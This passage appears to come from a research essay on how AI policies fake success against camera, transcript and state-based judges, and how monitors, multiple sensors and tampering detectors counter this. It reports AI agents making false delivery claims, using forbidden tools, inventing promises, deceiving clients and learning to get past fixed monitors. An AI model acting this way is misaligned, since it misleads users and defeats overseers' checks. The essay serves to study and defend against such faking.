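A second camera gives the overseer evidence that doesn't depend on the system's own account. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind it can look similar from one angle. A camera at the side would show the difference. If the overseer studies every view, a fake has to match the intended outcome in all of them to look exactly like it.

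### What a second view rules out

From the front camera, a hovering robot hand looks like it is grasping the object, so an overseer who is 90% sure of a grasp values hovering and grasping equally, at 9. Adding a side camera that shows the gap between the hand and the object lowers the value of hovering to 0 and raises the value of grasping to 10. Standard RLHF then gives the robot no incentive to hover.

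Training might produce another fake, such as fingers that touch the object on both sides without gripping it. This would look like a grasp on both cameras, but a pressure sensor in the fingertips would detect the missing grip. Each new sensor leaves fewer possible fakes, and those that remain tend to require more of the real work. With enough sensors, grasping the object may be easier than faking it.

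Extra views can also help a learner that knows the overseer's beliefs, by reducing the ambiguity (the differences in return that feedback can't reveal). Extra views never increase the ambiguity if the overseer's belief after the front view alone is the average of the beliefs the overseer would hold after also seeing the side view, weighted by how likely each side image seems. In the example, a 90% chance of a side image that proves a grasp and a 10% chance of one that proves a hover average out to the original belief of 90% grasp and 10% hover.

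Any change to the returns that goes unnoticed with both cameras would also go unnoticed with the front camera alone. A change goes unnoticed with both cameras when it averages to zero under every belief the overseer could hold after seeing both. The overseer's belief after seeing only the front camera is a weighted average of those beliefs, so the change averages to zero under that belief too.

An overseer who updates by Bayes' rule always meets this condition, but a confused one may not. Suppose adding the side images confuses the overseer so much that it considers a grasp and a hover equally likely whatever the images show. The overseer would then not notice if the value of a grasp rose by 1 and the value of a hover fell by 1, although it would have noticed with the front camera alone. Extra views can confuse automated judges. For example, GPT-5 and Gemini reported several robots after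 receiving images from two cameras.

### Readings taken from elsewhere

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how many independent readings are enough. In the paper's model, some states distort the reward the agent observes, as when a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the distortion has no limit, no policy can reduce its worst-case loss below half of the largest possible loss. For every reward function, there is a reversed one that makes the good states bad, and some pattern of distortion makes both produce exactly the same readings. A policy that does well under one reward function therefore does badly under the other.

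Knowing that false reward readings are rare doesn't solve the problem. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" constructs environments where at most two states give false readings, and where an agent that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward can still lose nearly all the reward available. With 100 states that might give false readings, it can lose 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. This happens because the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a false reading.

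The situation improves if the agent can learn about one state while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose at most q states distort readings. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it gets a reading

- from a state known to be safe, or
- from more than 2q different states.

In the second case, at most q of the readings are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and win a majority vote.

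If a fake can fool only one camera at a time, an overseer with three cameras can find the correct reading by majority vote. With only two, the overseer can see that they disagree but not which one is right. If a fake can fool two cameras at once, the overseer needs five. Any such limit is hard to justify because it must hold for every behavior that training could reach, and training favors behaviors that fool more cameras. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one where every reading is corrupted consistently.

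Their theorem also assumes that errors depend on where a reading comes from. That fits a faulty sensor or a blocked camera, but not a judge that misinterprets what is clearly visible. Robometer's scores barely depended on which drawer the instruction named, so it would probably make the same mistake from five angles. When one such judge scores five images, the result is much closer to one independent vote than to five.

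If no extra readings are available, the agent can choose at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the highest. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this limits the average loss to about 0.06, provided that high rewards are common and the agent can stay in the state it chooses. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a later method, in which the overseer is asked to approve an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes. For a natural class of distortions, tampering with the feedback then doesn't benefit the agent. The method doesn't help an overseer who misjudges the action.

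### Average, vote or lowest score

Most of the robot systems with several cameras score each view separately and average the results. A fake can remain profitable under this rule even if it fools only one camera. Suppose that six cameras score three kinds of episode from 0 to 1:

| Episode | Scores from the six cameras | Average | Middle score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success, one camera blocked | 0.9 five times, 0.2 once | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
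| Fake that fools one camera | 1.0 once, 0.2 five times | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Honest attempt that falls short | 0.3 six times | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When scores are averaged across cameras, the fake scores higher than the honest attempt, so faking can become more common early in training, when real successes are rare. With k cameras, the fake's average is 0.2 + 0.8/k, which stays above 0.3 until there are eight cameras. Averaging also rewards gradual progress in faking, since with six cameras, each additional one the policy fools adds about 0.13 to the score.

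The lowest score offers no such path, because fooling five of the six cameras doesn't raise it. One camera that wasn't fooled would be enough if errors only made episodes look better than they were, but cameras also miss real successes. In the table, one blocked camera gives a real success the same score as the fake. If six cameras each independently showed a real success 80% of the time, all six would show it only 26% of the time. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a robot can learn from a judge that misses a third of successes, but the lowest score would miss about three-quarters. Here, the middle score handles both problems until a fake fools most of the cameras.

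Joint fusion uses one model to score all the images together. Such a model could learn that a visible gap in the side view outweighs apparent contact in the front view, and that a blocked camera is no evidence of failure. A fixed rule applied to separate scores can't do this, because a score of 0.2 doesn't show whether the camera recorded a failure or the back of the robot's arm. But the model may not learn these things if its training data contains no fakes.

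### Policies trained with several cameras

*RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) used six cameras to train a simulated arm to pick up a red cube. A vision-language model scored each camera's image by how well it matched a short description of the current stage (approaching, aligning or grasping). Training used the plain average of the six scores, which could differ substantially at the same instant. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) averaged scores from three cameras instead, using weights that the developer adjusts for each task.

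The finished *RMTL* system grasped the cube in about 98% of 1,000 test episodes. The experiments don't show how much the extra cameras contributed, because Ateş and colleagues did not train a policy with the three stage descriptions and only one camera. They did try a single description of the whole task with one camera and with six, and neither version learned it.

Faking also offered little reward. The visual reward ranged from −1 to 0 at each step, and the episode ended with a bonus of 1 when the simulator confirmed that the arm had lifted the cube. A deceptive pose could at best avoid further negative reward, not earn the bonus.

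Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, provide a more direct comparison of views. They tested their method on nine humanoid tasks, such as running and sitting down, and ten manipulation tasks. It adds visual guidance to the ordinary task reward in four steps:

1. The software records some of the policy's episodes as video, each from one of four directions chosen at random.
2. A vision-language model scores how well each video matches a description of the task.
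3. A second model learns to predict from the robot's state which episodes score higher.
4. The policy receives extra reward for states that resemble those in its best-scoring episodes, and this extra reward fades as its behavior approaches them.

Here, each judge sees an episode from only one side, and the views are combined over many episodes. A pose that looks good from only one direction would therefore score well in some videos and badly in others. This is closer to averaging the views than to joint fusion.

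MVR had the best average rank among five methods on both sets of tasks. On four humanoid tasks, its developers also compared the random mix with each fixed camera. The table shows average returns, out of a possible 1,000, over three training runs.

| Task | 90° camera | Best single camera | Random mix of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 929 | 931 (270°) | 919 |
| Run | 651 | 875 (180°) | 749 |
| Slide | 639 | 658 (270°) | 735 |
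| Sit (hard version) | 659 | 724 (270°) | 757 |

The paper reports that going from the 90° camera to four views raised returns by 98, 96 and 98 on the last three tasks, enough to pass the benchmark's success thresholds. Compared with the best single camera for each task, using four views raised returns by 77 on sliding and 33 on sitting, but lowered them by 126 on running. Returns varied a great deal between runs on some tasks, so the smaller differences may be chance. Using four views is most helpful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which camera is best.

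These numbers measure how well the robot performed rather than how often it fooled the judge. The task reward stayed in place throughout, so a robot that only appeared to run would have lost reward for not moving forward. In one case, the sitting task, the cameras instead corrected the task reward, which was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, even if it was perched on the edge or sitting on a chair leg. The visual guidance gave those poses low values.

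### Scoring two cameras together

Tu and colleagues studied how to combine scores from several cameras. They first tested the original Robometer on 30 recordings of a simulated robot picking up a cube. Its scores from the best single camera correlated with true progress at 0.79. Averaging the scores from the best and worst cameras lowered the correlation to 0.43, and averaging all five gave 0.50. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view isn't reliably better, since it did worse than equal weights on a peg-insertion task (0.65 against 0.74).

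The alternative, AnyviewMeter, is a version of Robometer fine-tuned for each task. It receives two simultaneous images and each camera's position and direction, and its attention layers can relate the images before it estimates progress. On four simulated tasks, its average error was 41–69% lower than the error from averaging single-camera models' estimates.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the averaged models had no information about camera positions. Another test, on the cube-picking task, helps separate the effects. The errors below are averaged over four groups of cameras, on a scale where 0 is no progress and 1 is completion.

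| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| One camera | 0.107 |
| Two cameras, estimates averaged | 0.106 |
| Two cameras, scored together, positions unknown | 0.039 |
| Two cameras, scored together, positions known | 0.035 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from scoring the images together. The second camera added almost nothing when the estimates were averaged instead. On a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the gain was smaller, and the average error over three tasks fell from 0.103 to 0.081.

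Better estimates of progress don't necessarily mean less faking. Tu and colleagues excluded failure clips that had no progress labels from their error figures, and their real-robot recordings contained no failures. They say their results don't establish robust failure detection, and they have not yet trained a policy on AnyviewMeter's scores. They also warn that two views can agree even when neither shows the evidence that matters.

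Neither these studies nor the earlier camera test with GPT-5 and Gemini compared how often the same policy fakes when trained against one view and when trained against several. The expectation that extra cameras reduce faking therefore rests on the argument that a fake has to match every view, and on the better progress estimates that extra views give. The size of any reduction is unknown.

### When every sensor is fooled

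If a fake matches the real outcome in every view, no way of combining the scores can expose it. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets around this case. Each example has several measurements of an outcome. In some examples, all the measurements are positive although the outcome did not occur, so the average, the vote and the lowest score are all perfect.

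| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Result of the detection methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves the diamond in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story reaches its profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | Best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
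| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three features that an edited version should then have | Best method beat the baselines but fell well short of a classifier trained on true labels |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | 5 to 10 test cases | No method beat the baselines |

In one vault example, the program removes the diamond and still passes all three checks. It leaves a rock that is just as hard, and it makes the vault always report a diamond's shine and print the word "Diamond".

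The detection methods look for signs of the trick inside a language model. The most consistent one works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model to predict the measurements from the program or story. As with Christiano, Cotra and Xu's imaginary vault, information about any tampering should then be in the model.
2. Collect examples where the measurements contradict one another, along with simple, trusted examples where people are sure that nobody tampered.
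3. Train a small classifier to tell these two groups apart from the model's internal activity.
4. Apply the classifier to examples where every measurement is positive, and treat those that resemble the contradictory group as probable fakes.

Multiple sensors are useful for more than voting. If an AI system tries to hack two cameras but succeeds with only one, the conflicting footage is an example of what tampering looks like. The hope is that hacking both cameras leaves similar traces in the model, even though the footage agrees.

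The method did best where contradictory measurements were good evidence of tampering. In the function dataset they aren't, because a program with an innocent mistake also passes some tests and fails others. (The paper is inconsistent about the vault results, describing the four methods in one place as nearly matching a classifier trained on true labels and in another as not coming close.)

A more serious limitation is that the examples were fixed. Roger and colleagues did not train a policy against their detectors, and they warn that a policy under training has an incentive to avoid leaving contradictory measurements. The detector learns from examples with such contradictions, so it would then have too few. The researchers suggest having people write examples of partly successful tampering, or training a separate model to produce them in a safe environment.

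Another approach doesn't need examples of failed tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason a model predicts reassuring observations, then testing whether that reason applies to a new case. The model's calculation should be different when the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault than when it appears because someone replaced the video.

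Attempts to put this into practice have had mixed results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that new methods for tracing a model's calculations did not consistently beat simpler ones that only check whether its internal activity looks unusual. Detection was very good on many tasks but not all, and it improved when the researchers examined cases in batches instead of one at a time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested language models deliberately trained to behave differently in certain contexts, and also found strong performance only on some tasks.

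Even a perfect tampering detector would need measurements that are reliable when nobody interferes with them. Roger and colleagues expect such measurements to be feasible for an AI system that runs a power plant, because the main failures, such as buying electricity instead of generating it, are concrete and show up quickly. They see a harder problem with an AI system that does research, because if people can recognize good work only once the full solution exists, no short-term measurement would reveal that the system was holding back.

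## Does access to the state or the full record solve the problem?

A sensor can mismeasure the state. When an agent works in software, developers can often read its files or database directly instead. They can also show the judge the whole transcript, give it tools to inspect the finished work, or ask users for a rating only after they have seen the consequences.

### Checking the end state

*ClawGym II* (2026) describes scoring the files and services an agent leaves behind, either with a program that applies fixed tests or with a stronger model that grades them against a rubric. A confident closing message earns no reward if the work is missing. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer openings hardly increased when the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawer or from images re-rendered from that record.

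Somebody still has to decide what to check. *ProCredit* (2026) measures progress as the share of checks that the current state passes:

Φ(s) = (checks passed in state s) / (all checks)

In its example, an agent must change a time and switch off two entries, Gym and Work. Reading the list earns nothing. Changing the time and switching off Gym each raise Φ, but the agent leaves Work on, so it gets no separate reward for completing the task.

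Φ includes only checks that fail at the start, so an idle agent scores zero. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write training environments for other models, including the programs that check the results. Its baseline, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, wrote a permit-issuing task whose check gave a score of 0.2 to an agent that did nothing, because one of the required documents already existed. *ProCredit*'s rule would prevent that, but it also excludes any check that unrelated files are still intact, since such a check passes at the start. Another part of the reward has to account for damage to unrelated files.

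A second check from the same baseline gave full reward to an attempt in which the agent made a false statement. The agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorized route and report the delivery status accurately. In two recorded attempts, it first tried a route it had no permission to use, and the tool rejected the delivery. The agent apologized for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". It later obtained permission and delivered the clips in both attempts, and both received full reward. The check covered the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the rest of the catalogue, but not the agent's messages.

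Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration and give no rate. The reward also didn't favor the false claim over the apology. Under the reweighting rule, behaviors with equal scores keep their relative frequency, so training on this check would make the false claim neither more nor less common relative to the apology. This kind of check is even less useful against false claims about reading a file, such as those in OverclaimBench, because the file looks the same whether or not the agent opened it.

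An end-state check can also reward a lucky guess. In one of the *EnvOpt* environments, the user gave an ambiguous booking reference, and an agent passed if it cancelled the right booking, even if it hadn't asked which one the user meant. A reviewing agent spotted this, and the check was revised to require asking first. The revised check initially accepted only clarifications that contained a question mark, but a second review removed that requirement as unnecessary. In another environment, the agent had to archive each file before deleting it. The repaired check compares the complete file system with the expected one and also uses the action log, because the final files alone don't show the order of events.

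### Reading every step

Hadi Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* tests how much a judge gains from seeing a transcript, which records the agent's steps as well as the result. It uses a simulated refund desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate the case, and reply truthfully. The desk's software will pay a refund even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, as a real payment system might.

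The 400 labeled runs consist of 100 correct ones and 50 for each of six faults. A program made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run. Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged:

- looking up the order again instead of reading the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- paying a refund without the eligibility check
- refunding the wrong amount

In the other two, the agent stops before resolving the case or adds an invented promise to its reply.

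Because every faulty run has a correct original, Mohammadi can calculate paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their originals it flags. The reply-only judge described earlier flagged 34–76% of the faults that leave the reply unchanged, but its paired discrimination was exactly zero. The judge was reacting to the kind of case. It flagged 23 of 34 correct refunds but none of 50 correct escalations in three other scenarios, so its apparent detection rate was highest for faults that occur only when a refund is due. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20–26% of these faults, again with no discrimination.

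The same 14-billion-parameter model, given every step and told to check each one, caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Since both the view and the instruction had changed, Mohammadi then varied them separately:

| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Discrimination, faults absent from the reply | Discrimination, invented promises | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
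| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.18 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0% |

A judge needed to see the agent's steps to catch faults that the reply doesn't reveal, but even then it could miss some. When told to judge the reply, the model flagged all 100 refunds that were unauthorized or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice.

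Neither the extra evidence nor the instruction helped much with invented promises. One reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In the original test, it caught one of the four invented promises, an apology voucher, every time, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Its explanations usually mentioned the reply, and in 11 of the 41 misses it named the invented promise and accepted it. A majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without improving the result, because the judge mostly made the same mistakes in each sample.

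The judge had all the evidence it needed here, so the failure came from misreading it. A natural remedy is to have the judge look, as a separate task, for a tool result that supports each claim in the reply, but Mohammadi did not test this.

The perfect score on hidden faults also comes from artificial faults. When the same 14-billion-parameter model produced its own runs as the refund agent, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that read like a resolution, although the agent had only looked up the order. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. The counts are small and the same model was both agent and judge, but training could reward fakes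 like the seven that the step-checking judge missed.

### Better instructions for the judge

Since the instruction matters, one could try to improve it automatically. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads transcripts but cannot see the final state. A model reads runs that the judge got wrong, together with the correct verdicts, and rewrites the rubric. The software keeps the new rubric if it does at least as well as the best earlier one on a separate set of runs.

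On 62 customer-service runs, 52 of which had failed, the new rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6. That is a third fewer, although the paper describes it as roughly half. In one of the three corrected runs, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent announced a successful booking. The generic rubric had passed this run even though the error was in the transcript.

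Three runs are too few to rule out chance. With either rubric, the judge also recognized only 2 of the 10 real successes, so six of the eight runs it passed under the new rubric were failures. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more than missed successes because a false pass can put a broken agent into use. That is a good reason to prefer the new rubric for evaluation, but a judge whose approvals are wrong 75% of the time would be a poor source of reward.

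### Letting the judge investigate

A judge can examine the finished work instead of relying on the agent's record. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges with tools, instructs the judge to treat the agent's success as only a claim and to inspect the environment to confirm that the expected changes exist and are correct. Zhuge and colleagues (2025), whom Mohammadi cites, found that a judge able to inspect intermediate work outperformed an ordinary language-model judge.

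*VeriCUA* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a graphical interface:

1. The judge writes a list of conditions for success and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If the evidence already settles the verdict, it stops.
3. Otherwise, a second model, the probe, interacts with the live environment to gather evidence on the unresolved conditions.
4. The judge updates its list and may request more probing until it reaches a fixed limit.

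A judge could send a test message to probe the email auto-reply that stayed on after an agent had supposedly switched it off. A reply would expose the error even if nobody had noticed the wrong data type in the transcript. But the judge has to think of the test, and the limit on probing may leave some conditions unresolved.

Tools can also help a judge that works only from video. The judge in *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) first describes 32 frames without being given the task, so the expected outcome should be less likely to bias its description toward success. It then rechecks uncertain points using original frames, enlarged details and motion tracks. These tools might reduce misreading, but they can't recover what the camera didn't record.

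*Learning What to Change* (2026) combines several kinds of access to train educational agents. The software records the workspace before and after every tool call, and a program checks the effects of the calls, their order and whether the agent damaged protected data. Serious damage sets the reward to zero. Otherwise, a language model grades the teaching using the conversation, saved files, final records and tool results. A well-written answer therefore can't make up for a corrupted record. The grader can also check the agent's claims against this evidence, but it may not do so, as the invented promises at the refund desk showed.

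Checking the state is easiest in a simulator, where each attempt can start from an identical copy of the workspace. Quinn and colleagues point out that in a live system, the decisive test may be an action that must be avoided, such as issuing a refund or placing an order just to grade the agent. Reading a database is usually safer, but many outcomes aren't in any database, such as whether a legal argument is sound or whether a patient understood the advice. For physical tasks outside a simulator, reading the state means installing sensors, which can also be blocked or fooled.

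### Training a monitor alongside the agent

The refund desk tests used finished runs, but during training a policy can adapt to whatever the judge misses. Li and colleagues address this with e-PoG, in which a monitor that reads the transcript keeps learning as the agent learns.

The agent first receives its ordinary reward, usually based on the outcome. The monitor then either reports no problem or makes an accusation, which consists of a quotation of the suspect behavior, a quotation of the evidence and a one-sentence explanation. After a program confirms that the quotations are genuine, a third model, the verifier, which remains fixed, decides whether they support the accusation. A supported accusation raises the monitor's reward and lowers the agent's, while an unsupported one lowers only the monitor's. This method relies on the monitor to find the agent's shortcuts, rather than on the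 agent to confess them.

The theory extends Lang and colleagues' accounting. Let P(π) be the average verified penalty for policy π before scaling, and let λ be the scale. As before, Δ(π) is the amount by which the overseer overrates π on average. A policy's total payoff is then

J(π) + Δ(π) − λP(π)

If the best policy, π*, is also honest, it pays no penalty under a perfect verifier. A dishonest policy therefore does worse than π* whenever

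λP(π) > Δ(π) − Δ(π*)

In words, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from evaluation error. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, the overseer overrates hiding errors by 1.5 and rates open logging correctly. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, which occurs in half the episodes, the condition requires λ/2 > 1.5, or λ above 3. If it catches only half of them, λ must exceed 6. (The condition is stricter than necessary. Hiding errors also lowers true return by 0.5, so with perfect detection any λ above 2 would do.)

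In the theory, a correct report from the monitor scores at least c more than an incorrect one, where c is the reward for a correct accusation. Real verifiers make mistakes, but if the verifier's average score for any given report is off by at most ε, the advantage is still at least c − 2ε. The monitor therefore still has a reason to report correctly as long as ε is below c/2, provided the penalty is also large enough to allow for the errors.

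Li and colleagues measured an ε of 0.18c for their main verifier. The theorem requires a limit on the worst case, but the published figure is twice the average rate at which the verifier rejected valid accusations. That average can be low even if one type of deception gets past the verifier every time, and training would push the model toward that type.

The experiments used three tasks:

- **Role-playing:** The agent plays a professional whose private log records a past misdeed, and a client asks about the consequences.
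- **Search:** The agent answers questions by searching the web. It also has a tool that returns the correct answer, which its instructions forbid it to use.
- **Shopping:** The agent buys a product that fits a description, and has two forbidden tools that make this easier.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest agent. For search and shopping, a success counts only if the agent used no forbidden tool.

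| Training | Role-playing: deceptive answers | Search: success | Search: used forbidden tool | Shopping: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Task reward and general safety training | 18.1% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor, verdicts only | 80.1% | 35.1% | 37.0% | 76.6% |
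| Fixed monitor, accusations with evidence | 96.6% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
| e-PoG | 7.2% | 47.4% | 0% | 85.9% |
| e-PoG, weaker monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 0% | 85.2% |

The comparison between e-PoG and the fixed monitor that supplies evidence is the most informative, because the only intended difference is whether the monitor keeps learning. With a fixed monitor, deception could fall at first and then rise sharply once the agent found wording the monitor accepted. But results for fixed monitors varied a lot, and the same fixed design left 22% of role-playing answers deceptive with a smaller agent, Qwen3-4B. The verdict-only monitor is also a weak baseline, because Li and colleagues did not let it reason before answering.

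In the role-playing task, the reward model received the private log and the agent's reasoning. After training on its scores, the smallest Gemma agent still gave deceptive answers 93% of the time and Qwen3-4B 77%, both close to their starting rates. Full access did not enable the reward model to detect omitted motives or invented excuses. Under e-PoG, 6–9% of each of the three agents' answers remained deceptive.

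The search and shopping results are less surprising. Using a forbidden tool leaves an explicit entry in the log, so a one-line rule could catch it, or the developer could remove the tool. A model can also use a forbidden tool without hiding it. After training on task reward alone, Qwen3-8B used the forbidden search tool in every episode but concealed this in its list of sources only 5% of the time.

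In the weaker-monitor test, a 3-billion-parameter model monitored the 8-billion-parameter agent. The monitor needed more updates before it found the violations, but the final results were about as good. The verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from. The test therefore shows that a weaker model can learn to find evidence for a verifier of the agent's own size, but not that weak models can oversee a strong one by themselves. All the agents were also far smaller than today's leading models.

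Rewarding a model based on what a judge reads in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model can learn to leave out thoughts that lower its reward.

### Waiting for the consequences

Sometimes neither the transcript nor the end state shows whether the user was well served, but the user finds out later. *RLHS* delays the rating until then. In its simulated shop, a customer asks a chatbot about products, decides whether to buy, learns whether the purchase meets their requirement and only then rates the conversation.

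Customers who rate the chatbot immediately have to predict how their purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make them more optimistic by exaggerating. Having customers rate it after the outcome removes much of the benefit of exaggerating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so the researchers had a language model simulate the outcomes. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps if it doesn't see the chatbot's statements, because the chatbot then can't make the forecast more favorable by exaggerating.

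The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one product, training can reward the chatbot for recommending it. An independent simulator prevents persuasion, but the chatbot can exploit the simulator's fixed errors.

To test the trained chatbots, the researchers recruited 200 people, each of whom used one of two versions of Llama-3-8B in one of ten shopping scenarios. One version had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after the simulated outcome. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on whether a cheaper suitable product was available.

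| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, but the second rating showed a clear difference. This is good evidence that hindsight training produced a more useful chatbot in this shop. It is weaker evidence about learning from people in hindsight, because a language model supplied all the training ratings and the participants chose among questions with prewritten answers.

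The shop is also a favorable case because it involves one decision, one requirement and a clear result soon afterwards. Even there, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The researchers acknowledge that long, complicated chains of consequences would need a more adaptive simulation. Someone who receives a security audit may not discover a missed flaw for years, and may never connect a later break-in to the audit.

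### How much inspection is enough?

Careful judging takes more time and computation. At the refund desk, checking every step took 10.4 seconds per run, compared with 3.5 for reading only the reply, and used about twice as many tokens. Those runs have only about six steps, while a software agent may take hundreds. Random inspection can reduce the time and computation needed, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

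Suppose that a fault raises the agent's score by g. A judge inspects a random share s of runs and subtracts λ for each run it flags. If D is its paired discrimination, the fault costs the agent an average of λ × s × D more than the same run without the fault. Faking stops paying when

λ × s × D > g

With g = 1 and a judge that catches every fault and flags no correct runs, the penalty λ must exceed 1 if the judge inspects every run, or 10 if it inspects a tenth of them. At the refund desk, checking the steps of every tenth run would take about one second per run, averaged over all runs, which is less time than reading every reply. For the invented promises, where D was 0.18, λ would have to exceed 5.6 even if the judge inspected every run. For faults the judge can't see, D is zero and no penalty is large enough.

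Large penalties make false alarms more harmful. With λ at 10, an honest run that the step-checking judge wrongly flags would lose ten times what the fault could have gained. The judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of runs were faulty, almost half of all flags would be wrong.

D can also fall during training, as it did when Li and colleagues' agents learned to get past fixed monitors. A value measured before training may therefore be too high, and developers would need to measure it again on the behavior the policy has since learned.
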